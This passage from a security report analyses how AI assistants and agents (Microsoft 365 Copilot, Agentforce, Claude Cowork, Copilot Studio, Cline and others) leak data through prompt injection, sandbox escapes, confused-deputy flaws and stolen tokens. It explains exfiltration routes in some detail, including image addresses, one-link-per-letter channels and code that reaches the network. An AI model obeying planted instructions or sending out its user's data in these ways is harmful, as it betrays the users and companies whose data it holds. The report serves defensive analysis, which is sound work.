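Many of these requests start on the vendor's servers and never cross the company's own network, so the company's firewall can't block them.

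### EchoLeak: from incoming mail to outgoing request

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the path from published material and did not reproduce the attack themselves:

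1. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence, with no attachment.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and retrieval added the email to the context alongside internal material.
3. The model followed the planted instructions and wrote sensitive details from the context into an image address in its answer.
4. The employee's program displayed the answer and automatically requested the image.
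5. The request went to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages, and that service contacted the outsider's server.
6. The outsider's server recorded the address, including the stolen details.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Copilot's automated processing alone was enough to start the attack. Reddy and Gujral are more cautious and assume that the employee at least occasionally asks Copilot something. Copilot's answer did not mention the outsider's email, so nothing pointed her to the cause.

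Microsoft had three safeguards along this path, and all of them failed. A classifier was meant to detect planted instructions in incoming content, a filter was meant to remove outside links from answers, and a content security policy was meant to limit the domains from which the browser could load images. The policy permitted the Teams service, so the browser's request complied with it even though the data ended up elsewhere.

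Layers like these protect less against a patient attacker than they appear to. Suppose each of three safeguards lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker would need about a million attempts to pass all three by luck. But an attacker who can see which safeguard stopped them can work on one at a time, needing about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. Anyone with their own Copilot account can get at least some of this information from the answers on their screen.

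Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June and told SiliconANGLE and others that it had found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

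The only known thefts using EchoLeak were the researchers' own demonstrations, so Reddy and Gujral overstate when they describe it as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of a leak already found in a dozen products. Those earlier attacks also put private data into a web address, but as he describes them, the victim clicked a link. EchoLeak was new mainly because it worked without a click in a product that large companies had connected to their mail.

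### When a trusted domain stops being trustworthy

A list of permitted domains has the advantage that ordinary software can enforce it without judging whether a text is hostile. But the list has to be correct, and it can become wrong even if nobody edits it.

In September 2025, Sasi Levi and the security company Noma Security published a flaw of this kind, called ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce, which lets companies build AI agents on their customer records. The outsider's text came in through a web form for potential customers. When an employee asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent collected other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

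Salesforce had a content security policy that should have stopped the browser from loading the image. But the policy still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, as Willison explains in his notes on the case. The researchers registered that domain, so the policy allowed the agent to send the customer data to their server, where it appeared in the log.

Salesforce removed the expired domain from its list, then added a separate control that prevents its agents from producing links to untrusted domains. The remaining entries are safe only while their owners keep control of the domains, so a company that keeps such a list has to check the registrations regularly, including those of domains it no longer uses.

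In November 2025, the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity could visit only permitted domains, but Google's default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor demonstrated that text planted on a web page could make the agent collect credentials and send them to such an address.

According to Willison, Google told another researcher that a related leak through images was intended behaviour. But Google's page for people who report flaws listed data theft through planted instructions as a known issue that the company was working to fix. These statements are hard to reconcile, and a customer who read only one could be misled about whether a fix was coming.

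### Permitted destinations that still carry data

Data can leave even through a domain that a reputable company controls if outsiders have accounts there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, by default allows outgoing web traffic only to certain domains. One is the domain of Anthropic's API, which customers use to send requests and store files.

In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to this interface with the attacker's credentials. The files stayed on Anthropic's systems during the upload, but they went into the attacker's account, and he could download them later. Checking the domain could not prevent this, because legitimate and stolen uploads went to the same domain.

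The reach condition explains the difference. It is met when the assistant can write somewhere that a particular outsider can read. A list of domains shows only whose servers receive the data. That is enough to judge reach for a website that only one company can read, but not for file stores, mail services or public repositories, where thousands of customers share a domain. For those, the software would have to check which account the data is going to.

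A stricter control is to allow only specific addresses rather than whole domains. Anthropic did this with web fetch, the tool that Claude's ordinary chat product uses to read web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. If the model added private data to the end of one of these addresses, the tool would not open the altered address.

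The tool made an exception for links found on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 that a website could use this exception to learn a user's name, home city and employer. The site offered the agent a set of links. Each link the agent chose gave the site some information, and several choices together spelled out a word.

A little arithmetic shows how much such choices can carry. If an outsider can observe which of *k* permitted addresses the agent opens, and the agent opens *n* of them in order, the number of different messages it can send is:

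messages = kⁿ

With 26 links, one for each letter, the assistant can spell out any eight-letter name in eight requests. No single address contains private data, so a filter that checks addresses for names or prices would find nothing. The limit on addresses slows the theft and makes it impractical for long documents, but an attacker can still steal something as short as a password or a price.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward. It closed the hole by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This makes the tool less useful, because people normally read a website by following links.

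Attackers could get data out of other products in similar ways. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also covers ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that used a fixed set of web addresses, each standing for a letter, digit or space. Each request sent out one character, so a six-digit sign-in code would take six requests.

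Tools without any such restriction leak much faster. *Takedown* (2025) examined the page-fetching tools of several coding agents and found one that worked without the user's approval. An attacker could make that agent send out anything in its context, which by default included the files open on the user's screen. Combined with the agent's other weaknesses, this gave the attacker access to any file on the user's system. Notion's agents had a related problem in September 2025, when a search tool also accepted web addresses. An instruction planted in a PDF could make the agent send a company's client list to an outsider through a search.

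### Messages sent to the user herself

An agent that can email strangers has an obvious way to leak data, so developers often require the user's approval before it sends anything. Microsoft made an exception in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent for longer tasks, by letting it send messages to the user's own inbox without approval.

An email from the buyer to herself could leak data even though it stayed inside the company, because it could contain an image from an outside server. When she opened the email, her mail program requested the image and sent that server whatever the agent had written into the image's address.

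The address could also carry a download link to a file. Microsoft's file storage service, OneDrive, can create links that work without a sign-in, and Willison noted in May 2026 that an agent following planted instructions could leak one. The outsider could then download the whole file. The size of an outgoing request is therefore a poor guide to how much data is at risk.

### Code that reaches the network

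Language models are unreliable at long calculations, so many assistants write and run a short program instead. If the buyer asks for a chart of delivery times, Copilot may write the code, run it and put the chart in its answer. Such code normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no connection to the internet. If the isolation fails, the code can contact the outsider's server directly and send far more data than an image address can hold.

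*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes such a failure, which the research team at the data security company Rubrik discovered. An employee gave Copilot a document containing hidden instructions and asked about it. This gave the attacker a live connection to the employee's Copilot, through which he could type a request, read the full answer and decide what to ask next. The employee saw only a harmless reply about the document.

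Copilot's code sandbox could not reach the internet, but the machine it ran on could, according to *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese HeadTopics report on a briefing Lahav gave in November 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, had a severity score of 8.8. Rubrik reported it in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward.

Lahav acknowledges that Reprompt, the attack on the consumer version of Copilot, had already used a similar back-and-forth with the attacker's server. Reprompt relied on internet access that Copilot was supposed to have, whereas ChatMate created a connection that Microsoft had meant to prevent. A company that had turned off web access for its assistant might reasonably have thought it was safe from both.

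PromptArmor found a comparable failure in Copilot Cowork. Users can give this agent "Skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks, and often download them from the internet. In PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, a user asks the agent to compare a contract with a proposal, using a Skill that contains a malicious script. The script produces the comparison but also connects to the attacker's server, which sends commands and receives their results.

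The attacker could take Outlook mail, SharePoint files and the chat history. Clicking the stop button didn't help, because programs already running in the sandbox continued after the agent's turn ended. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August. The malicious script is closer to conventional malware than to prompt injection, since the user installed it herself, but PromptArmor says planted text could have sent data out the same way.

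### ReLeak: three more exits in Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. The team is now called Cato AI Labs and is part of the network security company Cato Networks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a return to Copilot one year after EchoLeak.

Each attack began with an email that the employee never had to open. When she asked Copilot an ordinary question, retrieval could add the email to the context, and Copilot then gathered confidential information that she had permission to see. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* describes the three exits:

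- **Image.** Copilot put the data in an image address. The browser requested the image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed the request on to the outsider's server.
- **Saved file.** Copilot put a link containing the data in a file on OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background services followed the link and delivered the data.
- **Code.** Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to the outsider's server.

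Theft through files is unusual because the data leaves after the conversation. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026), a report on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, describes Cato's tests with ordinary Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot had created. The data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation, even if nobody opened the file. An employee who noticed something odd and closed the chat would not have stopped the transfer.

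The code exit (CVE-2026-78501) has a severity score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4. SecurityLab could not confirm public scores for the image exit (CVE-2026-124115) or the file exit (CVE-2026-124132). Agents that customers build with Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the code exit affected them.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft released the fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so the last flaw to be fixed stayed open for between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported it. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

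That is only partly reassuring. Customers would have had difficulty noticing an attack through the file exit, because the request came from Microsoft's servers and didn't involve the employee's computer. A lack of customer reports fits with the absence of known victims of EchoLeak or SearchLeak, but it is weak evidence about exits that customers can't observe. Microsoft is better placed to search its own records.

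### How Microsoft defends Copilot

Microsoft's defences cover most of the path data takes. Reddy and Gujral list the classifier for planted instructions, the filter for outside links and the content security policy. They also cite second-hand reports that Microsoft's fixes after EchoLeak added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in certain cases.

*SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, a June 2026 press article reposted by SoylentNews, describes further restrictions on how data can leave through Copilot. Copilot can't submit web forms or send emails, which rules out the simplest ways to send data out. Microsoft also displays some of its output as plain text so that the browser won't load anything from it. Copilot can contact Microsoft's domains freely but needs explicit approval for most others. The email restriction doesn't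 apply to every Copilot product, since Copilot Cowork could already send messages to its user's inbox.

Microsoft's documentation also says that the code sandbox has no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Cato's code exit made this untrue until the repair. That was a more serious failure than a classifier missing an email. Nobody expects a classifier to catch everything, but a customer might connect sensitive data because Microsoft says the code can't reach the network.

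Microsoft fixes flaws like these on its own servers, which protects every customer at once without IT departments having to install an update. It also means customers can't inspect the fix. Administrators have to rely on Microsoft, or on researchers who retest the product, to know whether data can still leave by a particular route.

### Why closing one exit leaves the others

The reach condition has a single term for the exit, but an assistant usually has several channels. For a session *s* and an outsider *a*, the term can be written out as:

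exit(s, a) = e₁ or e₂ or … or eₘ

Each *e* is true if data can reach the outsider through that channel. The whole term is false only if every *e* is false. Closing a channel makes its *e* false, but a new feature can add another *e* that is true.

The main findings in Microsoft's business products since 2025 follow this pattern.

| Finding | How the attacker's text or code entered | How the data left | Repair |
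|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image, through Teams | May 2025 |
| ChatMate | Document | Code | April 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Image, through Bing | June 2026 |
| Copilot Cowork sandbox | Downloaded Skill | Code | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Email | Image through Bing, saved file, code | September to November 2026 |

SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) needed a click, after which data left through Bing's image search while Copilot was still writing its answer. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, but less than ten weeks later Cato had reported a similar route through Bing that needed no click. Blocking a route for one attack evidently doesn't guarantee that the next attack can't use the same service.

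After these repairs, Copilot still meets the other two parts of the reach condition, because it reads messages from strangers and can open whatever its user can open. SecurityLab reports that Copilot still treated some instructions from untrusted sources as part of its task after Microsoft strengthened its defences. Microsoft could remove either kind of access entirely, but customers pay for an assistant that can read a supplier's email and compare it with last year's contract.

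Five findings in two years could mean that Copilot is getting worse, or that more people are examining it with better tools. Copilot is a popular target for researchers because many companies use it, and a reward of $48,000 gives them another reason. Cato also used AI agents to generate test cases and learn from Copilot's refusals, so the team may have found flaws that a manual search would have missed. We also can't tell from the number of findings how many ways remain for data to leave through Copilot.

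The sequence is better evidence of what the repairs did. They had not stopped Copilot from obeying planted text, because ReLeak's emails still had an effect. By then, Copilot's maker had known about the problem for more than a year and had a strong commercial reason to fix it. New features made the task harder, since an assistant that creates files and runs code has more ways to send data out than one that only writes answers.

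Willison concludes that developers should concentrate on blocking the ways data can leave, because this usually reduces an assistant's usefulness less than removing its access to private data or outside text. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests from ChatGPT, is based on the same reasoning. But the buyer also wants her agent to ask late suppliers for a new delivery date, so it has to send them messages, which can contain anything else the agent has read.

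## Agents and suppliers that hold their own credentials

An assistant working for a buyer can open only what the buyer can open, but an agent that matches invoices overnight signs in with its own standing credential. The systems it calls apply that credential's permissions to every request, so someone with little access can gain much more by getting the agent to act for them. Anyone who steals the credential can use those permissions directly, without going through the agent.

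### A support agent that can read every customer record

Suppose the buyer's company also runs a support agent. Customers reach it through a chat window on the website, and staff can use it too. It reads the customer database through a service account with access to all 30,000 records, because any customer might write in.

When a customer asks about a late delivery, the model calls a tool and fills in a customer number. The tool queries the database with a service account's key. The database checks that the service account may read the record, then returns it. The database receives no information about who is typing in the chat, so it would return the same record to a stranger who supplied that number.

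Let A(u) be the set of records that a person *u* may open, and S the set that the service account can open. If nothing else checks the request, *u* can reach all of S through the agent. The access that *u* gains is everything in S that is not in A(u):

extra(u) = S \ A(u)

| Who asks | Records this person may open | Extra records through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | 1 | 29,999 |
| A trainee in the support team | 200 | 29,800 |
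| The buyer | 0 | 30,000 |
| The head of support | 30,000 | 0 |

The head of support gains nothing, so if she is the only person who tests the agent before launch, she won't notice a problem.

The developer has probably told the model to discuss only the customer's own orders, but that instruction is just text in the context, and the model may not follow it. It is safer for the tool to check who is signed in and return only the records in S that this user may see, S ∩ A(u). Quarkslab repaired its medical chatbot this way. The check requires a signed-in user. If the agent also answers email, the tool has only the sender's address, which an attacker can forge, so it can't reliably determine A(u).

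The database's log has the same gap. It may show that the service account read record 18,204 at 14:05. If the agent was holding 30 conversations at the time, an investigator can't tell which of the 30 people asked for the record. She has to match the entry against the agent's own log, if the company kept one.

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a travel-booking agent that its researchers built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. They stored invented customer data in SharePoint. According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a simple prompt injection made the agent reveal several customers' records, including credit card details. The researchers also got the agent to reduce the price of a trip to $0, because it had permission to edit bookings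 as well as read them.

Tenable's researchers typed their request directly to the agent. Direct injection matters little when an assistant has only its user's permissions, but here it gave them other people's data. Tenable, which sells security software, chose the agent's permissions itself, so the test doesn't show how many companies have made the same choices.

Some companies let anyone start an agent. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises the consultancy McKinsey for configuring its customer service agent to respond to any email. At Black Hat in 2025, Zenity took the customer database from a replica of this kind of agent, which was connected to Salesforce. It did not target McKinsey's own agent. According to Zenity's account for the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested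 that it was mainly a classifier that recognised the planted text. If so, the agent still had access to every customer record, and an attack that the classifier missed could reach those records.

### The Copilot Studio flaw CVE-2026-21520

In November 2025, Capsule Security, a company that protects AI agents, found another way to attack Copilot Studio agents. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), an outsider entered text in a SharePoint form, and the agent treated it as instructions and used its connected actions to email customer data to the outsider. The attack relied on the agent's ability to send email, an ordinary feature that customer service agents need.

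Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, according to diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, a repost of a VentureBeat article. "Exfiltrated anyway" refers to Capsule's testing, in which a safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious but the data still left, and not to a failure of the patch. CSO Online (2026) reported that Microsoft made the fix on its side and customers had nothing to install.

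Microsoft published the public catalogue entry, CVE Program's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 22 January. It gives a severity score of 7.5 and says that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information, but it doesn't mention prompt injection or the form. An administrator who read it that week would not have learned how the data got out until Capsule published the details in April. Two days after the entry was published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that listed no exploitation but rated the attack as one that criminals could automate.

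Microsoft filed the flaw under command injection, the category for programs that pass outside text into a command without neutralising it. David C's objection to classing prompt injection with such flaws applies here, because engineers know how to fix command injection completely. Kale writes in SC Media that the patch closed one path for data but did not fix the underlying problem. He also reports Capsule's view that it was highly unusual for a prompt injection in an agent platform to get a CVE number.

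Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which Salesforce has patched. An attacker could plant text in a public form for potential customers and make the agent email out sales records. ForcedLeak had used the same type of form seven months earlier. Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak by stopping agents from producing links to untrusted domains, which would not prevent theft by email. CSO Online reported that the newer flaw did not receive a CVE number, although the researchers considered it critical. Companies that track vulnerabilities by CVE number would therefore have missed it.

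### Google's service agents

An attacker inside a company can misuse a standing credential without planting any text. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported on research by the security company XM Cyber into Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems.

When a customer uses Vertex AI, Google creates accounts called service agents, which its services use to work on the customer's data. These accounts often have broad permissions, and because Google manages them, the customer's administrators may never look at them. The researchers Eli Shparaga and Erez Hasson found that someone with minimal permissions could take over these accounts in two parts of the platform: Agent Engine, which runs agents, and Ray, which spreads large computations over many machines.

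An attacker who did this could read every chat session, the notes that agents had saved in memory, and possibly sensitive files in the customer's cloud storage. In Ray, he could take full control of the cluster of machines. He would first need some access, such as a junior employee's account, but that would normally let him do far less.

Google replied that the services were "working as intended", so customers can't count on a patch. The Hacker News therefore advises them to review who holds the Viewer role and to prevent unauthorised code from running. Google may have replied this way because it regards anyone with a role in a project as trusted. But a company that gives a contractor a role called Viewer is unlikely to expect that role to expose the contents of everyone's chats.

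### The confused-deputy warning in MCP

The documentation for MCP, the common format for connecting models to tools, warns of a confused deputy problem in MCP proxy servers, which connect AI programs to another company's service. The problem doesn't involve a language model.

Suppose the buyer's company runs a proxy so that several AI programs can use its sales database. The database vendor's sign-in server identifies each program by a client ID. The proxy has only one, so the sign-in server sees the same ID whichever AI program is behind the request. The AI programs register with the proxy, which gives each of them an ID of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

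1. An account manager connects a legitimate AI program and approves its access. The sign-in server stores a cookie in her browser, recording that she has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers his own program with the proxy and gives his own server as the address for replies.
3. He sends her a link that starts a sign-in for his program, and she clicks it.
4. The sign-in server recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips the approval screen.
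5. The attacker's server receives an authorisation code, a temporary string that a program exchanges for a token.
6. He exchanges the code and can then use the database as the account manager.

Her approval was for a different program. The proxy cannot indicate which of its clients it is serving, just as Hardy's compiler could not indicate which of its two authorities it was using.

The attack needs four conditions: a single client ID for the proxy, open registration of new programs, a cookie that records consent, and no separate consent step at the proxy. The proxy's developer has the most control over the last condition, so the documentation requires a consent step. Before forwarding a user to the vendor's sign-in server, the proxy must check whether she has approved the program requesting access. If she hasn't, it must show her a page with the program's name, the access requested and the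 address that will receive the result. That address must match the registered one exactly. Any cookie that records her decision must apply to only one program, and the proxy must not set it until she has agreed.

Model Context Protocol (2026), the July edition of the specification, still contains the warning. It also deprecates the form of open registration that the attack uses, but proxies that support this form remain exposed.

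Obsidian Security, which protects business software, found weaknesses of this kind in real products and reported them to the companies. *MCP OAuth 2.1 Authentication*, published by AuthZed, which sells software for managing permissions, describes two of these flaws, not actual thefts. Bypassing the consent step on the payment company Square's MCP server could have given an attacker access to merchants' profiles. Obsidian also showed how one click could let an attacker take over an account on the website builder Wix's server.

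A new consent page helps only if the account manager reads it. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all permission prompts, but those appeared many times a day. A page that appears only when someone connects a new program may get more attention, particularly if it names a program she doesn't recognise.

The documentation also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it unchanged. The receiving service may treat the token as already checked by the server, and its log may show the wrong program as the source of the request. Investigators would then face the same difficulty as with the support agent's service account.

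Another rule applies when work continues over several requests and the server gives the user a handle, such as a shopping cart number, to send back each time. The server must check who is sending the handle and not treat it as proof of identity. Otherwise, anyone who obtains or guesses the handle can see or change another person's cart. The customer database lacked this check, so it returned a record to whoever supplied the number.

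A malicious server that an agent connects to could try to get at the agent's cloud credentials. Programs running on a cloud provider's machines can usually collect their credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. During sign-in, an MCP client fetches addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server could supply the internal one. The MCP documentation tells developers to protect clients that run on servers, for example by blocking requests to internal addresses.

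### How a public issue reached Cline's users

Most of the flaws described so far caused no known harm outside tests, but the attack on the AI coding assistant Cline reached its users. This account comes from the blog astral100, which lists the journalist Brian Krebs and the security company Snyk among its sources.

Cline's developers publish their code on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening a public "issue". They had set up an AI agent to sort these issues and decide which needed attention. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue.

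On 28 January 2026, an attacker opened an issue on Cline's GitHub repository with a title that looked like a performance report. The title contained instructions to install a package from a particular GitHub repository, and the triage agent carried them out with Cline's authority. The attacker then exploited other weaknesses to publish a malicious package as an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent with access to the whole system, on about 4,000 developers' machines without their owners' consent.

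The attacker needed no exit channel, because he wanted to change something rather than read it. Prompt injection through the planted title gave him only a foothold in Cline's automated systems, and the damage depended on what he could reach from there. If the triage agent had only been able to label issues, the same title might have caused nothing worse than a wrong label.

The security firm Grith.ai compared the attack to a confused deputy in the supply chain. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and the compromised update passed that authority to an agent they had never evaluated. The attack did not depend on developers making a mistake, since security teams tell people to install official updates.

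A month later, another attacker used AI assistants that were already on developers' machines. Two versions of an extension for Trivy, a security scanner, contained code that started the victim's own coding assistants, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, in modes with few restrictions. The code told them to inspect the system and report what they found. It then tried to send out the results by using the victim's stored sign-in to create a GitHub repository. The flaw, CVE-2026-28353, has the maximum severity score of 10. The astral100 post fairly describes it as a confused deputy recruiting other deputies. But the extension could already run code on the machine, so the assistants mainly saved the attacker the work of searching it.

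### The tokens stolen from Drift

A company also relies on its suppliers to protect the tokens it has given them. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on company websites. It needs to look up and record sales contacts, so customers connect it to their own systems, and it keeps an OAuth token for each connection.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens in a campaign that Google's threat intelligence group made public on 26 August. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2025) calls it a widespread data theft campaign. Foulger leads threat research at the security company Darktrace.

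The attackers had no need for prompt injection. With a stolen credential, the reach condition is much shorter:

reach(a, o) = there is a credential c such that holds(a, c) and opens(c, o)

The thief uses the token to connect directly to the system and download any data it gives access to. Making the model ignore all planted instructions would not have stopped the theft, nor would blocking every way for data to leave through the chat window. Multi-factor authentication wouldn't have helped either, because a program uses its token after the user has approved access and doesn't sign in again. The thief's requests look like Drift's to the customer's system, though they may come from an unfamiliar address or ask for far more records than usual.

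Stealing tokens from a supplier can also affect more organisations than planting text in one company's mail. A supplier with 1,000 customers may store 1,000 sets of tokens, and a single theft can expose all of them.

Drift is an AI product, but any sales tool with the same tokens would have been as attractive to a thief. AI matters mainly because companies are connecting many new suppliers to their data in a short time. To estimate its exposure, a company could start by listing every outside product that holds a token to its systems, including those it tried once and forgot.

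Suppliers of AI components have also lost credentials. In March 2026, a group called Team PCP compromised LiteLLM, software that developers use to send requests to models from different companies. CloudSEK's *AI Supply Chain Breach* says this is believed to be the largest supply chain attack on AI infrastructure, though CloudSEK sells threat intelligence and has a commercial interest in making attacks sound serious. The FBI also warned in July that criminals linked to the group were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the break-in.

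An attacker can reach an organisation through a supplier's AI assistant. The Hacker News lists four flaws in The Librarian, an AI personal assistant, that let an attacker reach the supplier's administrator console and cloud environment. A customer could do little about this except choose the supplier carefully and limit what the supplier's token could access.

### Data that staff give to unapproved tools

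Employees also pass company data to AI suppliers that their employer has never assessed. A buyer in a hurry might paste a supplier's contract into a free chatbot and ask for the main risks. She is allowed to read the contract, so no permission check stops her. No attacker is involved, and she gets a useful answer.

The company loses most of its control over the copy of the contract that the buyer gives the chatbot. The chatbot receives only the text, without the original file's sensitivity label. If the buyer uses a personal account, the company can't search the conversation in its own audit logs or delete it. How long the chatbot's supplier keeps the contract, and whether it may use it for training, depend on terms that the buyer accepted for herself. The company may also have promised the other party to keep the contract confidential.

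Connecting a work mailbox to an AI tool exposes more than pasting in a single contract, and the supplier receives a token that may keep working after the employee stops using the tool. A company can block unapproved connections in the systems it manages and known chatbot sites on its own network, but it can't prevent an employee from photographing a page with their phone. An approved assistant that does the job well probably reduces the temptation to use unapproved tools more than a ban does, although it brings the exposure to planted text described in earlier sections.

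### AI account keys as loot

The keys that companies use to pay for AI services have become valuable in themselves. In November 2026, an attacker collected thousands of them in a campaign that CloudSEK named React2Keys. The attacker broke in through React2Shell, a flaw that let outsiders run code on a server without signing in. The flaw was in software that many websites run on, and patches had been available since December 2025.

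Websites need credentials to connect to databases, payment companies and AI models, and often store them together on the server. In one hacking campaign, this let the attacker take them all at once. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* gives CloudSEK's count for 9 to 19 November.

| Type of credential | Number stolen |
|---|---|
| Application secrets | 20,636 |
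| Sign-in credentials, including OAuth tokens | 9,581 |
| Databases | 7,778 |
| Cloud services | 7,777 |
| Communication platforms | 3,100 |
| AI services | 2,989 |
| Payment services | 2,091 |
| Software development services | 166 |

AI keys made up only about 5.5% of the stolen credentials, but the attacker used stolen Claude Code, OpenAI and Google accounts to extend the campaign. He used stolen cloud accounts to pay for more servers. According to Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* (2026), he tested which AI keys still worked and what limits applied to them. He kept valid keys that had no credit left, in case their owners added more.

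The attack was highly automated. CloudSEK told the Indian news agency PTI that the attacker checked six public records of new website certificates every three minutes (Mint, *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days*, 2026). A company that put a vulnerable website online could therefore become a target within minutes. Clubic puts the number of affected organisations at more than 400. CloudSEK based its findings on the attacker's log of 1.9 million lines, which is better evidence than a survey, though the log may contain duplicates and expired keys.

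AI keys made up a larger share of the credentials stolen in an earlier operation. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes how the operation scanned millions of targets for the same flaw, React2Shell, and used it to break into more than 900. AI providers were the largest category of stolen credentials, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026). The operator used Claude Code to understand and repair his software, while separate tools carried out the break-ins. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Cisco's researchers tracked another campaign that used React2Shell to collect AI keys and cloud passwords.

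The owner may first learn of a theft from the bill. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* cites three cases of stolen AI access. One organisation faced charges of nearly $1 million, a company that tests AI lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key, and a software architect received a bill for $25,000. Okta sells sign-in security and presumably picked striking examples.

An attacker who steals a key that only works for model requests can run up the owner's bill but may not be able to read any of the company's documents. The database passwords and OAuth tokens stored beside it are more dangerous because they can give direct access to customer records. If the company responds to the break-in by cancelling only its AI keys, because those ran up the bill, the attacker can still use the passwords and tokens.

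Installing the patch doesn't cancel credentials the attacker has already copied. Each one works until it expires or the company revokes it, which is one reason to prefer short-lived credentials. The React2Keys attacker had also added his own access key to servers he had broken into, so he could return to a patched machine and collect the new credentials.

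## Limiting what a successful injection can reach

Short-lived credentials limit the damage if they are stolen. A company can take the same approach to instructions that an outsider has planted in text, by assuming that its assistant will sometimes follow them and limiting what the outsider gains when it does.

OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has identified prompt injection as the most significant risk for agents, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT*. David C's advice for the NCSC is more useful to a company deciding what to build: engineers should plan for an attacker who can use every tool the model can call.

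The reach condition is met when the assistant reads an outsider's text, has access to the data, and has a way to send the data out. A defence can remove any of the three, but each removal stops the assistant from doing some of the work the buyer wanted it for.

### Less data for the assistant to open

Cleaning up permissions reduces what the assistant can open in every session. In the invented company with 500 outside senders and 40,000 items, closing 10,000 overshared files to the assistant's user would cut the number of paths from 20 million to 15 million. The work takes weeks or months, and it doesn't protect the rival's quote, because the buyer needs access to it for her job.

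Per-task access is narrower. If software selects this week's supplier mail before the model reads any of it, planted text can't direct the assistant to older messages. However, the buyer can no longer ask open-ended questions, such as why the March delivery was late.

A company can also limit tools by task. The model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the software switches off the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested this kind of filter at Microsoft. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks into which testers can plant instructions. With GPT-4o, the filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20.

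The filter can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Short-lived credentials reduce the value of a stolen token. A token stolen at a random moment will work for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day one. However, short-lived credentials make the agent that matches invoices at night depend on a renewal system, and the agent stops if that system fails. A thief with automated tools may need only a few minutes, and gains much more by also taking the longer-lived token that renews the short one. Short-lived credentials also don't stop planted instructions,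 because the agent carries them out while its credential is valid.

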